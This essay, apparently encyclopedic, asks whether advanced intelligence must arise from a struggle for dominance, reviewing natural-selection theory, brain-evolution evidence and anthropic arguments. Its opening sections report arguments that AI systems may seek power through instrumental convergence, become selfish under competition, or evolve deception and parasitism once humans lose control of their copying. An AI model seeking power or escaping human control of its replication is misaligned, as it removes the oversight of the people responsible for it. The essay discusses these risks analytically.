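# Whether advanced intelligence is likely to arise from an evolutionary-style struggle for resources and dominance

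## The question and the evolutionary ideas behind it

Until engineers began building AI systems, every known general intelligence, meaning a mind able to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, had come from natural selection. Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable variants leave different numbers of copies or offspring. People often picture it as a contest in which organisms compete for food, territory and mates, and the losers leave few descendants. Because of that history, many people expect any advanced intelligence to try to survive, gather resources and seek dominance. Dominance here means priority over rivals in access to resources or decisions, won by force, threat or status. The expectation is nearly as old as evolutionary theory, since the novelist Samuel Butler predicted the supremacy of machines in 1863.

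The expectation rests on four claims, which people often run together.

1. Competition made animals intelligent. This is a claim about the past, and about which pressures favoured brains that learn and plan.
2. Selection reliably yields general intelligence. This is a claim about odds: given enough time and variation, would a process like evolution usually get there, or did it happen once by luck?
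3. AI development is a selection process of the same kind as the one that shaped animals.
4. Minds made by such a process want dominance.

Any of these four claims could be true even if the others are false. Rivalry might have driven the growth of ape brains, but that could be a fluke that evolution would seldom repeat elsewhere. Selection might produce intelligence fairly reliably, while engineers reach it another way. AI development might count as selection and still produce systems more like sheepdogs, which are bred to work with people, than wolves. Even if all four claims were false, an AI system could seek power for reasons unrelated to its ancestry, because survival and resources help with almost any goal, a thesis philosophers call instrumental convergence.

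Some researchers draw an analogy between AI development and evolution. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition between developers will subject AI systems to natural selection and so favour selfish ones. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, and that deception and parasitism reliably follow once humans lose control over the copying of such systems. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research statement released with the paper, Steels called it "inevitable" that AI development would draw on the power that produced the human mind.

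On the other side, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that AI development has so far resembled breeding domestic animals more than evolution in the wild. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that machines have no reason to crave dominance because natural selection did not make them. The psychologist Steven Pinker likewise treats intelligence and the wish to dominate as separate traits that happen to occur together in humans. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, accepts in *The Resource Frame* (2026) that selection acts on AI, but argues that it favors usefulness to people, not a system's own persistence.

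The two camps agree on several points. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry shares the view of Müller and colleagues that the debate about AI risk needs more evolutionary thinking and focuses too narrowly on the threshold of human-level intelligence. Boudry also grants, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry acknowledge in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), that uncontrolled evolution among AI systems would be a serious threat, but the two sides disagree about how near that situation is. A good part of the disagreement therefore concerns the third claim, and judging that claim requires knowing what counts as natural selection.

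### What natural selection requires

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's theory down to three conditions. In the wording that Lewontin later settled on, they are roughly these:

- Variation: members of a population differ in some trait.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
- Differential reproduction: different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

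The 1970 version instead required fitness itself to be heritable. (Fitness here means the expected number of copies or offspring a variant leaves in a given environment, not health or strength.) In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) uses an example to show that this requirement is too strong, and that it is enough for the trait to be heritable. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects the number of offspring by then.

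None of the conditions requires cells, genes or DNA. Lewontin concluded that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, whether it inherits traits through chromosomes or culture, and he could already cite an experiment on bare molecules. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and mutants that were copied faster made up a growing share of the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in quantity and the mutant took 2.0 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on the chemical. The chemical was a selection pressure, a feature of the environment that makes some heritable traits leave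 more copies than others.

Godfrey-Smith also thinks a population can evolve by natural selection when variation is not random but biased in a useful direction, though selection then explains less of the result. This matters for AI because engineers make most changes on purpose. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) goes further, using simulations to argue that a population can evolve by selection even if nothing in it reproduces, although biologists generally assume that reproduction is necessary.

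Lewontin's conditions are so easy to meet that meeting them settles rather little. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich concede that AI development meets them, but argue that processes can be more or less Darwinian. A typical computer virus, for example, copies itself well but never mutates, so it is a marginal case. In the clearest biological cases, small undirected changes pass from parent to offspring down separate branches of a family tree. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas freely across branches and sometimes replace a whole design at once. This argument seems right, but it is only a reason not to infer too much from the word "selection", and does not by itself show what AI systems will be like.

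### What Darwin meant by struggle

In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin wrote that he used the phrase "struggle for existence" "in a large and metaphorical sense", which covered more than combat. Two dogs in a famine literally struggle with each other over food. A plant at the edge of a desert struggles against drought, though Darwin thought it more proper to say that the plant depends on moisture. Mistletoe seedlings crowded on one branch struggle with one another, but mistletoe struggles with other fruiting plants only in the sense that birds may eat those plants' berries and spread their seeds instead. Darwin also counted success in leaving progeny as part of the struggle, and thought it more important than the life of the individual.

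Many deaths in nature involve no rival. Darwin once dug and cleared a plot three feet by two, so that no other plants could choke the seedlings, and marked each native weed as it came up. Of 357 seedlings, 295 died, mostly because of slugs and insects. A weed that tasted worse to slugs would have become more common there without taking anything from its neighbours.

Lewontin wrote that competition for a scarce resource is "not integral to the argument" for natural selection. Suppose two strains of bacteria start in equal numbers in more nutrient broth than they can use, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After two hours, each original cell of the faster strain has become 64 cells and each of the slower strain 16, so the faster strain has grown from half of the population to four-fifths. This is natural selection, even though the cells did not compete for food.

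The broth does run out eventually, which is why Darwin thought rivalry was nearly everywhere. All organisms tend to multiply geometrically, and no country could feed the resulting numbers, so something must limit them. Darwin thought that even climate works mainly by favoring some species over others in their competition, and that the struggle is almost wholly with the elements only in places like the Arctic or absolute desert. Competition is therefore a very common feature of natural selection on Earth, but it isn't part of the definition, so a new setting has to be examined for it.

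Competition does not always involve fighting. Darwin described stags and cocks that use horns and spurs to win mates, but he also described birds whose males sing or display while the females choose among them. These males compete for mates too, but they win without subduing their rivals. A struggle for resources or mates therefore need not be a struggle for dominance.

### Natural and artificial selection

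Darwin chose the name "natural selection" to mark its relation to artificial selection, in which breeders decide which animals or plants reproduce. Both processes work through variation, heredity and unequal numbers of offspring, but they favor different traits. "Man selects only for his own good", Darwin wrote, whereas natural selection builds up traits that benefit the organism bearing them.

The short-beaked tumbler pigeon shows the difference. Fanciers prized the small beak, but Darwin relayed a report that more of the best birds died in the egg than broke out of it, so fanciers helped them hatch. Every chick whose beak was too weak to break the shell would have died without that help, yet because fanciers wanted small beaks, the trait helped birds leave descendants.

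Breeders also change animals without meaning to. Darwin observed that people improve a breed when each tries to keep the best dogs, even if no one intends to change the breed. *Getting Back to Nature* (2019), a review of domestic animals and plants that have returned to the wild, lists both unintended human effects and deliberate selection among the causes of domestication, and notes that domestication can reverse. Humans who control breeding may therefore still get traits they did not intend.

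Godfrey-Smith thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, partly because preference and choice play a large role in many cases where no human is involved. A peahen choosing a mate affects the next generation much as a pigeon breeder does. The distinction matters in the dispute over AI, however, because it marks who decides which systems are copied, and on what basis. In the domestication of AI, humans make that decision and select for traits they want. Feral AI would copy itself and compete without humans deciding which copies persist. Müller and colleagues draw nearly the same contrast between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. Both scenarios are forms of selection and meet the three conditions.

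### The Price equation

The mathematics of selection is equally general. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form that amounts to this:

change in mean z = Cov(f / mean f, z) + average change in z between parent and offspring

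Here z is a number measuring the trait, and f is fitness. Dividing f by its mean gives each individual's fitness relative to the population average. Cov is covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring than average. The last term covers everything that makes offspring differ from their parents, such as mutation, weighting each parent by its share of the offspring.

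In a hypothetical population of 100, half have some trait, and z is 1 for those who have it and 0 for the rest. Those with the trait leave 1.2 offspring each on average and the others leave 1.0, so mean fitness is 1.1. If offspring copy their parents exactly, the last term is zero and the covariance term is about 0.045, so the share with the trait rises from 50% to about 54.5%. Counting the offspring directly gives the same result, because the 50 parents with the trait leave 60 of the 110 offspring. If the fitnesses stay the same, the share passes 86% after ten generations.

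Now suppose that copying is unreliable, so that one in ten offspring of trait-bearing parents lacks the trait, while no offspring gain it. The covariance is still 0.045, but the last term is about −0.055, so the trait's share falls to 49.1% even though selection favours it. Harris expects this term usually to lower fitness in organisms, since most mutations are harmful. When someone designs the offspring deliberately, the term could be large and either positive or negative.

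The equation has no term for what any individual wants. It applies equally to aggression, drought tolerance, a short beak or a pleasant manner with customers, and it also applies to Spiegelman's RNA, which wants nothing. Nor does it have a term for whether the winners harmed anyone. Suppose the trait is thrift, and its bearers raise 1.2 offspring on food from which others raise 1.0. Now suppose the trait is theft. Everyone would have raised 1.1 offspring, but each thief takes enough from a neighbour to raise 0.1 more, and the neighbour raises 0.1 fewer. In both populations the fitnesses are 1.2 and 1.0, and the trait goes from 50% to 54.5%. Only theft is a selfish trait, one that spreads its bearer's lineage (a parent and all its descendants) at others' expense. We can tell which case a given population resembles only by looking at how its members got their extra offspring.

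## What drove the evolution of intelligence in animals

Biologists have four main proposals for how intelligence helped animals leave more offspring than their neighbours. Clever animals may have outwitted rivals in their own group, found food that others missed, cooperated better, or learned more from those around them. Only outwitting rivals comes close to the struggle for dominance that people usually imagine. It is hard to choose among the proposals because nobody can rerun evolution with one cause removed, so most of the evidence comes from comparing living species and from mathematical models.

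### The cost of a large brain

*Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018) points out that most organisms thrive without a brain. Brains use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the energy the body burns at rest. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) puts the upkeep of a kilogram of brain at 313 megajoules a year, compared with 30 for a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (Dunbar, 2026) gives a ratio closer to twenty to one. Even on González-Forero's lower estimate, a 1.3 kg brain needs roughly 270 kilocalories a day.

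Growing a brain also has drawbacks. A human brain stops growing by about the age of ten, long before the body does. McElreath reports a proposal that devoting resources to the brain early slows the body's growth, so that human children stay small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer than young apes. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015) also lists longer parental care, difficult births and some mental illnesses as drawbacks.

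Selection tends to remove tissue whose benefits don't justify the energy it uses, yet brain size in the human lineage tripled over about four million years. An explanation therefore has to show how a larger brain helped our ancestors survive or reproduce, not just where the energy for it came from. For example, some researchers have suggested that human brains could grow larger because relatives helped mothers raise their young. *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* (2016) objects that a mother with energy to spare could instead have had more children, or bigger ones. Help with the children, or a richer diet, may provide enough energy for a large brain without making one useful.

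### The competing explanations

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is that rivalry made primates clever. If a few monkeys can remember who is allied with whom, they can pick fights they will win and so leave more offspring. After many generations, most of the group has this ability, and it no longer gives any monkey an edge. The advantage passes to monkeys that can fake an alliance, and later to monkeys that can spot the fakes. Each gain raises the skill that the next generation needs because the monkeys are competing with one another, whereas a problem like opening a nut stays just as hard when other monkeys get cleverer.

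Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis emphasizes the number of relationships an animal has to track. A group of 10 contains 45 pairs of animals, and a group of 50 contains 1,225. The biologist Richard Alexander and the anthropologist Mark Flinn tried to explain why humans became so much more intelligent than other primates. In their account, human ancestors overcame predators and hunger, which they called ecological dominance (mastery of the environment, not rank over rivals). Other humans then became the main obstacle to leaving descendants, and rival coalitions entered an arms race.

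Social life involves more than rivalry, though. The primatologist Frans de Waal, quoted in The Montreal Review's *Machiavellian intelligence in primates and Machiavelli*, felt uncomfortable calling chimpanzees Machiavellian. Waiting for the right moment to make peace with a rival also takes a good deal of intelligence, as does trading favours. Evidence that group life enlarges brains therefore does not by itself establish that rivalry is the cause.

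Ecological explanations start with the difficulty of finding food. Leaves are everywhere, but fruit ripens in scattered places at different times, and animals often have to get it out of a tough skin. An animal that remembers where and when to look will eat better. A related proposal, the cognitive buffer hypothesis, holds that flexible behaviour helps animals survive when conditions change, and that the resulting longer life makes up for the brain's slow growth. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that linked large brains to long lives in mammals, birds and amphibians, and cites one recent analysis of whales and dolphins that found the reverse.

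Cooperation could also favor intelligence. Two hunters may catch what neither could alone, but a partner can take the benefit and skip the work. An animal that remembers how each partner behaved can help those that will help it in return.

In the cultural brain hypothesis, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues treat the brain as a store of useful knowledge. A bigger brain holds more knowledge but needs more energy, and animals with more knowledge survive or breed better. If animals can copy one another accurately, they gain knowledge with less effort than by trial and error, which makes a bigger brain worth the extra energy. Bigger brains then leave more knowledge in the population for the next generation to copy. In simulations, most conditions produced animals that learn mainly by themselves, a smaller range produced social learners, and a very narrow range led to the runaway dependence on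 culture seen in humans. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (2021) treats this loop and the Machiavellian one as two versions of the social brain idea, since both are self-reinforcing. In the cultural loop, however, an animal benefits from its neighbours mainly by learning from them.

### Comparisons across species

In 1992 Dunbar compared primate species by their neocortex ratio, the size of the neocortex divided by the size of the rest of the brain. The neocortex is the brain's outer layer and handles much of learning and memory. Species that live in larger groups had higher ratios, while the share of fruit in the diet made no difference. For about two decades, group size was the leading explanation for how primate brains evolved.

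DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) found the opposite in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. They had data on more than 140 species, whereas older studies had at most 43, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*. They controlled for body size, since big animals have big brains, and for shared ancestry, since closely related species are not independent evidence. With these controls, fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and neither group size nor mating system predicted brain size.

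The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different measurements. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 published analyses. Sociality tended to go with absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet tended to go with brain size relative to the body, the measure DeCasien and colleagues had studied. Studies since DeCasien's have mostly supported a role for both. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) used a still larger sample. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) found consistent links with diet in primates and some with sociality, while in carnivores the best predictor was home range size.

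Sociality is hard to measure. DeCasien's account of the project, *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* (2017), describes two earlier studies of mating systems. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, the other in species where several males and several females mate with one another. Both studies presented their result as support for the social brain hypothesis. They used different species, and the hypothesis did not specify in advance which kind of society is the most demanding.

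Diet and group size may also have played different roles in the evolution of large brains. Dunbar argues in a 2026 paper that fruit provided the energy for large primate brains and that group life made them useful. The paper draws on 31 pairs of primate species for which anatomists had measured brain and body together. Within pairs, the species with the larger brain for its body tended to live in larger groups (a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match) and to eat more fruit (0.42). Of the possible causal orders among group size, brain size and body size, the data fitted the one in which larger groups led to larger brains, and larger brains to larger bodies. Dunbar attributes the larger groups to predators, because species that spend more time on the ground face more danger and live together for safety.

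This account is coherent, but the sample is small, time on the ground is only a rough guide to danger, and diet was not one of the three variables in the causal test. This kind of test cannot rule out causes it leaves out. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, make the general objection that cause and effect may be reversed. A brain that grew for some other reason could let a species manage larger groups or live in more changeable places.

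Animals with little social life offer a cleaner test. Basava and colleagues collected data on 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Most cephalopods live alone and die after breeding once, and many eat one another, so politics can hardly explain their large brains. Before running the analysis, the team registered its prediction that larger brains would go with richer habitats but not with sociality. Species living on or near the seafloor, where food is more plentiful and varied than in open water, did have larger brains. The effect was about two-thirds as strong as that of body size. The estimate for sociality was slightly negative, with a margin of error that included zero. The data are thin, with only habitat, depth and a crude division into solitary and gregarious species available for all 79, and the team does not claim that its correlations prove cause. Still, the result makes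 it hard to argue that large brains need complicated societies.

The pattern varies in other animals. Solitary African mole-rats have larger brains than social ones, as do solitary reptiles. Among insects, *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* (2026) explains why a more complex society might need simpler members. When workers specialise, each has less to do, and sterile workers don't compete to reproduce. However, the evidence from ants and bees is mixed, and some ants with larger colonies have larger-brained workers.

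All of these comparisons use brain size as a stand-in for intelligence, which is convenient but risky. Raia and Melchionna (2026), in *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage*, stress that primate brains were reorganised as well as enlarged as they evolved. Testing behaviour directly avoids this problem. The review *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025) describes a study that gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, an animal had to resist reaching straight for food behind a transparent barrier. Species with more varied diets did better, particularly among primates, and group size made no difference. Basava and colleagues add that in mammals and birds such scores track absolute brain size and have little to do with brain size relative to the body. If so, relative brain size, the measure that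 best supports the diet explanation, may be a poorer guide to intelligence than absolute brain size.

Other direct tests support a role for social life. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, report that Australian magpies from larger groups do better on cognitive tests than those from smaller groups. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) found a similar difference in brain size among wild fish of a single species. Comparing members of one species removes many differences that confuse comparisons between species, but growing up in a group may affect an animal's brain development without any evolution taking place. A recent meta-analysis cited by Basava and colleagues found a positive link between sociality and cognition overall, mostly from studies of primates, other mammals and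 birds.

It is also unclear whether social pressure produces general intelligence or only social skill. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (2013) compared six lemur species, and those that live in larger groups did better at a social task but no better at a nonsocial one. Perhaps a pressure improves performance on other kinds of problem only when it is unusually strong or combined with other pressures.

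### Models of how brains could have grown

Comparing animals shows which traits occur together. Researchers also build models that start with a proposed cause of intelligence, include the drawbacks of brains, and calculate what would evolve.

In *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (2006), the biologist Sergey Gavrilets and the computer scientist Aaron Vose modeled the Machiavellian arms race. Individuals in groups of 50 to 150 carry genes for how easily a brain learns a strategy and how many strategies it can hold. Both traits lower an individual's chance of surviving to adulthood. Males occasionally invent strategies for winning contests with other males, and others may learn them. Males who win more contests father more offspring.

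In these simulations, almost nothing happened for the first 5,000 to 25,000 generations, typically. Learning ability and the brain capacity to store strategies are useless without each other, so either trait alone was only a disadvantage. Eventually both appeared together by chance and lasted long enough for males to learn from one another. Both then increased rapidly until the burden of a large brain stopped the rise. Substantial abilities evolved within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations. At 23 years per generation, 10,000 generations is 230,000 years, which is quick by the standards of human evolution.

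The simulation shows only that the arms race is feasible. Gavrilets and Vose built the contest between males into the model and gave brains no other use, so it could not have shown an effect of food or cooperation. They state that they were testing whether the idea is plausible, not whether it happened. The reward for winning also mattered less than one might expect. In one set of runs, they cut the number of mates that a male who won every contest could have from 20 to 5, and average brain capacity fell only from 57 to 47.5, on a scale that ended at 64. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020) treats the model as one example of a broader process, in which any skill can drive runaway brain growth if it is hard to learn, passes accurately from one individual to another and helps its owner to reproduce. Ways of making stone tools could therefore have the same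 effect as tricks for beating rivals.

Cooperation can also start an arms race. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, evolved small artificial neural networks that played repeated games in pairs. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators get 6 points each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 7 while the cooperator gets 1. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but over many rounds a player can reward cooperation and punish cheating. The other was the snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector because doing the work alone is better than leaving it undone. Fifty networks played one another in every generation, and each lost fitness for every neuron it had. The team ran each game ten times for 50,000 generations and measured selection for intelligence as the covariance between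 fitness and number of neurons, essentially the covariance term of the Price equation.

Selection for intelligence was strongest when cooperation was spreading. A network needs no neurons to always defect or always cooperate. Neurons benefited networks that adjusted to their partner, for example by copying its last move or by giving up on a partner that never cooperated. As such networks became common, others evolved to exploit them, some by cooperating at first and then defecting. In the snowdrift game, selection for intelligence rose with the share of responsive networks. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only when at least half of all moves were cooperative.

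Rivalry and cooperation are hard to separate here. The networks became more intelligent by outwitting one another, but they had something to compete for only because cooperation was beneficial. The title of a follow-up by McNally and Jackson (2013) summarizes this connection: *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*. In the prisoner's dilemma, the more intelligent populations, those with more neurons, cooperated somewhat less on average, and their level of cooperation varied more widely.

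None of these models predicts how large a brain should be. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) tries to predict this in kilograms. It models females who divide their energy between growing the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain learns and stores skills, which females use to obtain more energy by meeting four kinds of challenge. González-Forero and Gardner estimated the energy needed to maintain each tissue largely from measurements, then searched through every mixture of challenges for the one that best reproduced adult human brain and body sizes.

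| Challenge | Example | Share in the best fit | Effect of a larger share on brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Foraging alone | 60% | Larger |
| Cooperative | Foraging with a partner | 30% | Smaller |
| Competition between individuals | Outsmarting a peer | 0% | Larger or smaller, depending on how quickly the benefits of learning tail off |
| Competition between groups | Two peers outsmarting two others | 10% | Usually smaller |

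The best-fitting mixture gave an adult brain of 1.28 kg, very close to the real figure for women. The percentages show how often a female faces each type of challenge when she has to win energy, not how much each type contributed to brain size. In this scenario, the cooperative and competitive challenges made the brain smaller than it would otherwise have been. Cooperation did so because a partner's skill can substitute for one's own.

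Competition did not reliably produce large brains, because when everyone's brain grows, rivals become harder to beat. The extra skill then brings in little extra energy, while the larger brain still has to be fed. Where competition was at all frequent, females often did better to stop putting energy into growth and reproduce early, and brain size cycled or collapsed. The arms race that is supposed to explain large brains can therefore leave animals short of energy. When competition did enlarge the brain, the body was too small for a human.

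In the model, brains also reached human size only if individuals kept benefiting from learning as their skill increased. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible, since a young person surrounded by skilled adults always has more to learn. McElreath notes that this suggestion remains speculative because the model contains no cultural process, and that a model fitted to humans has no clear bearing on other species. *A model for brain life history evolution* (2017), which presented an earlier version without social interaction, implied that processing food by pounding or cooking it might have been enough for the brain to grow substantially.

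The females in this model compete for energy but never for mates or status, so the 0% for rivalry between individuals applies only to rivalry over food. Gavrilets and Vose do model competition for mates, but their males never need to find food.

In González-Forero's later work, the cause is even less direct. The 2024 version of the model tracks change over evolutionary time and separates what selection acts on directly from what changes along with it. Selection acts directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which sets fertility. Brains evolve to be larger because, when the environment is demanding and learning continues to bring benefits, mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call human brain size a by-product of selection for fertility. The term can mislead, because brains in the model are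 still useful for obtaining energy, and selection doesn't act on their size directly only because the model assumes that skill has no effect on survival. They accept that future versions could drop this assumption.

They also compared the model with fossils, and the fit was uneven. The modeled path to *Homo sapiens* is fairly realistic, and larger-brained species take longer to grow up, as expected. But Neanderthals reach their final brain size far too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before it settles. The researchers had tuned at least eight of the 26 parameters to match human growth or adult size, and there is almost no independent evidence on how early humans divided their time among the four challenges. The model is the most precise account available of how a human-sized brain could be worth the energy it uses, but it is only one model,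 and another that included mates, status and culture might fit as well.

### How much of this was a struggle between rivals

The most direct comparative evidence that rivalry drove the evolution of intelligence is that primates with a larger neocortex deceive one another more often. National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys* reported this finding as the most rigorous test of the Machiavellian hypothesis up to then. But the correlation doesn't show whether the neocortex evolved through rivalry or evolved for something else, such as finding fruit, and was later used for deception. Gavrilets and Vose also expect brains to gain new uses, with a brain that evolved through rivalry later helping with tools, language and the climate.

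Much of the other social evidence concerns pressures other than rivalry. Dunbar argues that primates live in groups because of predators and need large brains to hold those groups together. In the cultural account, primates need large brains to learn. Links between group size and brain size support the Machiavellian hypothesis only to the extent that group members are rivals, and nobody has measured that extent.

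The ecological explanations also involve competition. González-Forero's model keeps the population at the limit that its resources can support, and females who obtain more energy leave more daughters within that limit. Darwin would have called this a struggle for existence, but these females gain by being better at getting food from the environment, not by defeating others.

Predators are a further complication because they can evolve too. Octopuses and their relatives evolved alongside fish that hunted them and competed with them for prey, and better camouflage on one side favors sharper eyesight on the other. This arms race is deadly, but it is not a struggle for dominance, because an octopus gains no rank by escaping a fish.

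The claim that competition made animals intelligent is therefore well supported if competition includes scarce food and predators, but much weaker if it means only contests for dominance within a species. Octopuses are mostly solitary and have large brains, so such contests were not necessary for large brains to evolve. They probably contributed in primates, where group life seems to matter and involves some conflict. They may have contributed more in humans, through competition for mates or between coalitions, but the evidence that they played a leading role comes mainly from a simulation that allowed no other cause.

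## Whether natural selection reliably produces general intelligence

Evolution has no foresight, yet it produced human intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that engineers, who can plan, should therefore be able to produce it too. Moravec compared the problem to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft. Chalmers reasoned from the premises that evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

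Both men were making a forecast at a time when no general AI existed. The argument also assumes that human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce, an assumption Shulman and Bostrom (2012) state openly in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* If evolution instead had to run on a vast number of planets before such intelligence arose on one of them, engineers copying evolution's method would need that many planets' worth of trials, and repeating even one planet's history would take an enormous amount of computation. Engineers using other methods would know that a solution exists, but not that anyone is likely to find it.

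Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life end up with human-level minds. In Hard Intelligence, there is no such path, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life happens to produce human-level minds.

### Why our own existence proves little

Intelligence evolved on Earth, the only planet anyone has examined closely, but this does not show that natural selection reliably produces it. Everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that outcome is common or rare. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories contain anyone to observe them.

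Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could easily have evolved on a planet where no animal had sonar, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. Finding intelligence here is not the same kind of evidence, because people could not have existed on a planet where intelligence never evolved.

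Philosophers disagree about how much you can learn from the fact that you exist, and there are two main answers. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in some group, called the reference class, such as all intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that, other things equal, your existence favours hypotheses on which there are many observers.

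Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of them, and you haven't seen your room number. On Self-Sampling alone, heads and tails are equally likely. Then you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in those rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Someone who also accepts Self-Indication starts out thinking tails is 100 times as likely, because tails creates 100 times as many people. After learning that they are in one of the first ten rooms, they think heads and tails are equally likely.

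Under Self-Sampling, with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, our existence favours neither Hard Intelligence nor Non-hard Intelligence, because all such beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet. Under Self-Indication, a person who began undecided should think Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence. Even evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference. But Self-Indication doesn't imply that intelligence evolves very easily. If it usually arose early, few observers would find, as we do, that it took billions of years.

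This is a very strong conclusion about biology to draw from so little biological evidence. Self-Indication also implies that if you start by giving any probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us, you should become certain that it does. Some philosophers accept such results, but the results are a good reason to look for another rule.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reach a more modest answer. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists somewhere by the probability that you, among all observers, are that person. Doubling the number of observers doubles the first probability and halves the second, so the number of observers cancels out, leaving only the probability that the universe contains any observers at all.

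Suppose there are a million planets where observers could arise. Whether the chance on each planet is one in ten or one in a thousand, the universe almost certainly contains observers, so we can't use our existence to tell which chance is right. If the chance is one in a billion, there is only about a one in a thousand chance that anyone exists anywhere, so our existence is strong evidence against it. The real number of habitable planets may be far larger than a million, in which case observers would be almost certain to exist even at much longer odds. On this view, which seems the most reasonable of the three, evidence about how often intelligence evolves has to come from the details of Earth's history, such as when things happened and how many times.

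### Counting the improbable steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligent life took between four and five billion years to appear on Earth, while the Sun's stable lifetime is about ten billion. Nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution with the life of a star, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it typically took far less time, we should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it typically takes far longer, and that most suitable planets never produce it. On the few that do, it has to appear before the star makes the planet uninhabitable.

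Carter proposed that intelligence requires one or more hard steps, which are necessary but unlikely in the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) gives the example of rolling two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws but a hard step with only a dozen.

Suppose that intelligence needs n hard steps, in order, within a window of T years. The chance of finishing all of them by time t is proportional to t^n. With four steps, half the window gives only one-sixteenth of the chance that the whole window gives, so most successes come late. On the planets that succeed, the dates of the steps are spread as if someone had thrown n darts at random along the window and then numbered them from left to right. The darts cut the window into n + 1 gaps, which are equal on average:

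average gap = T / (n + 1)

Four steps in five billion years therefore come, on average, after one, two, three and four billion years, with one billion years left.

The gaps don't depend on how hard each step is. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, imagined people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so almost everyone fails. In one successful run, the three hardest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, too close together to tell which was which. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would take an average of only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful runs.

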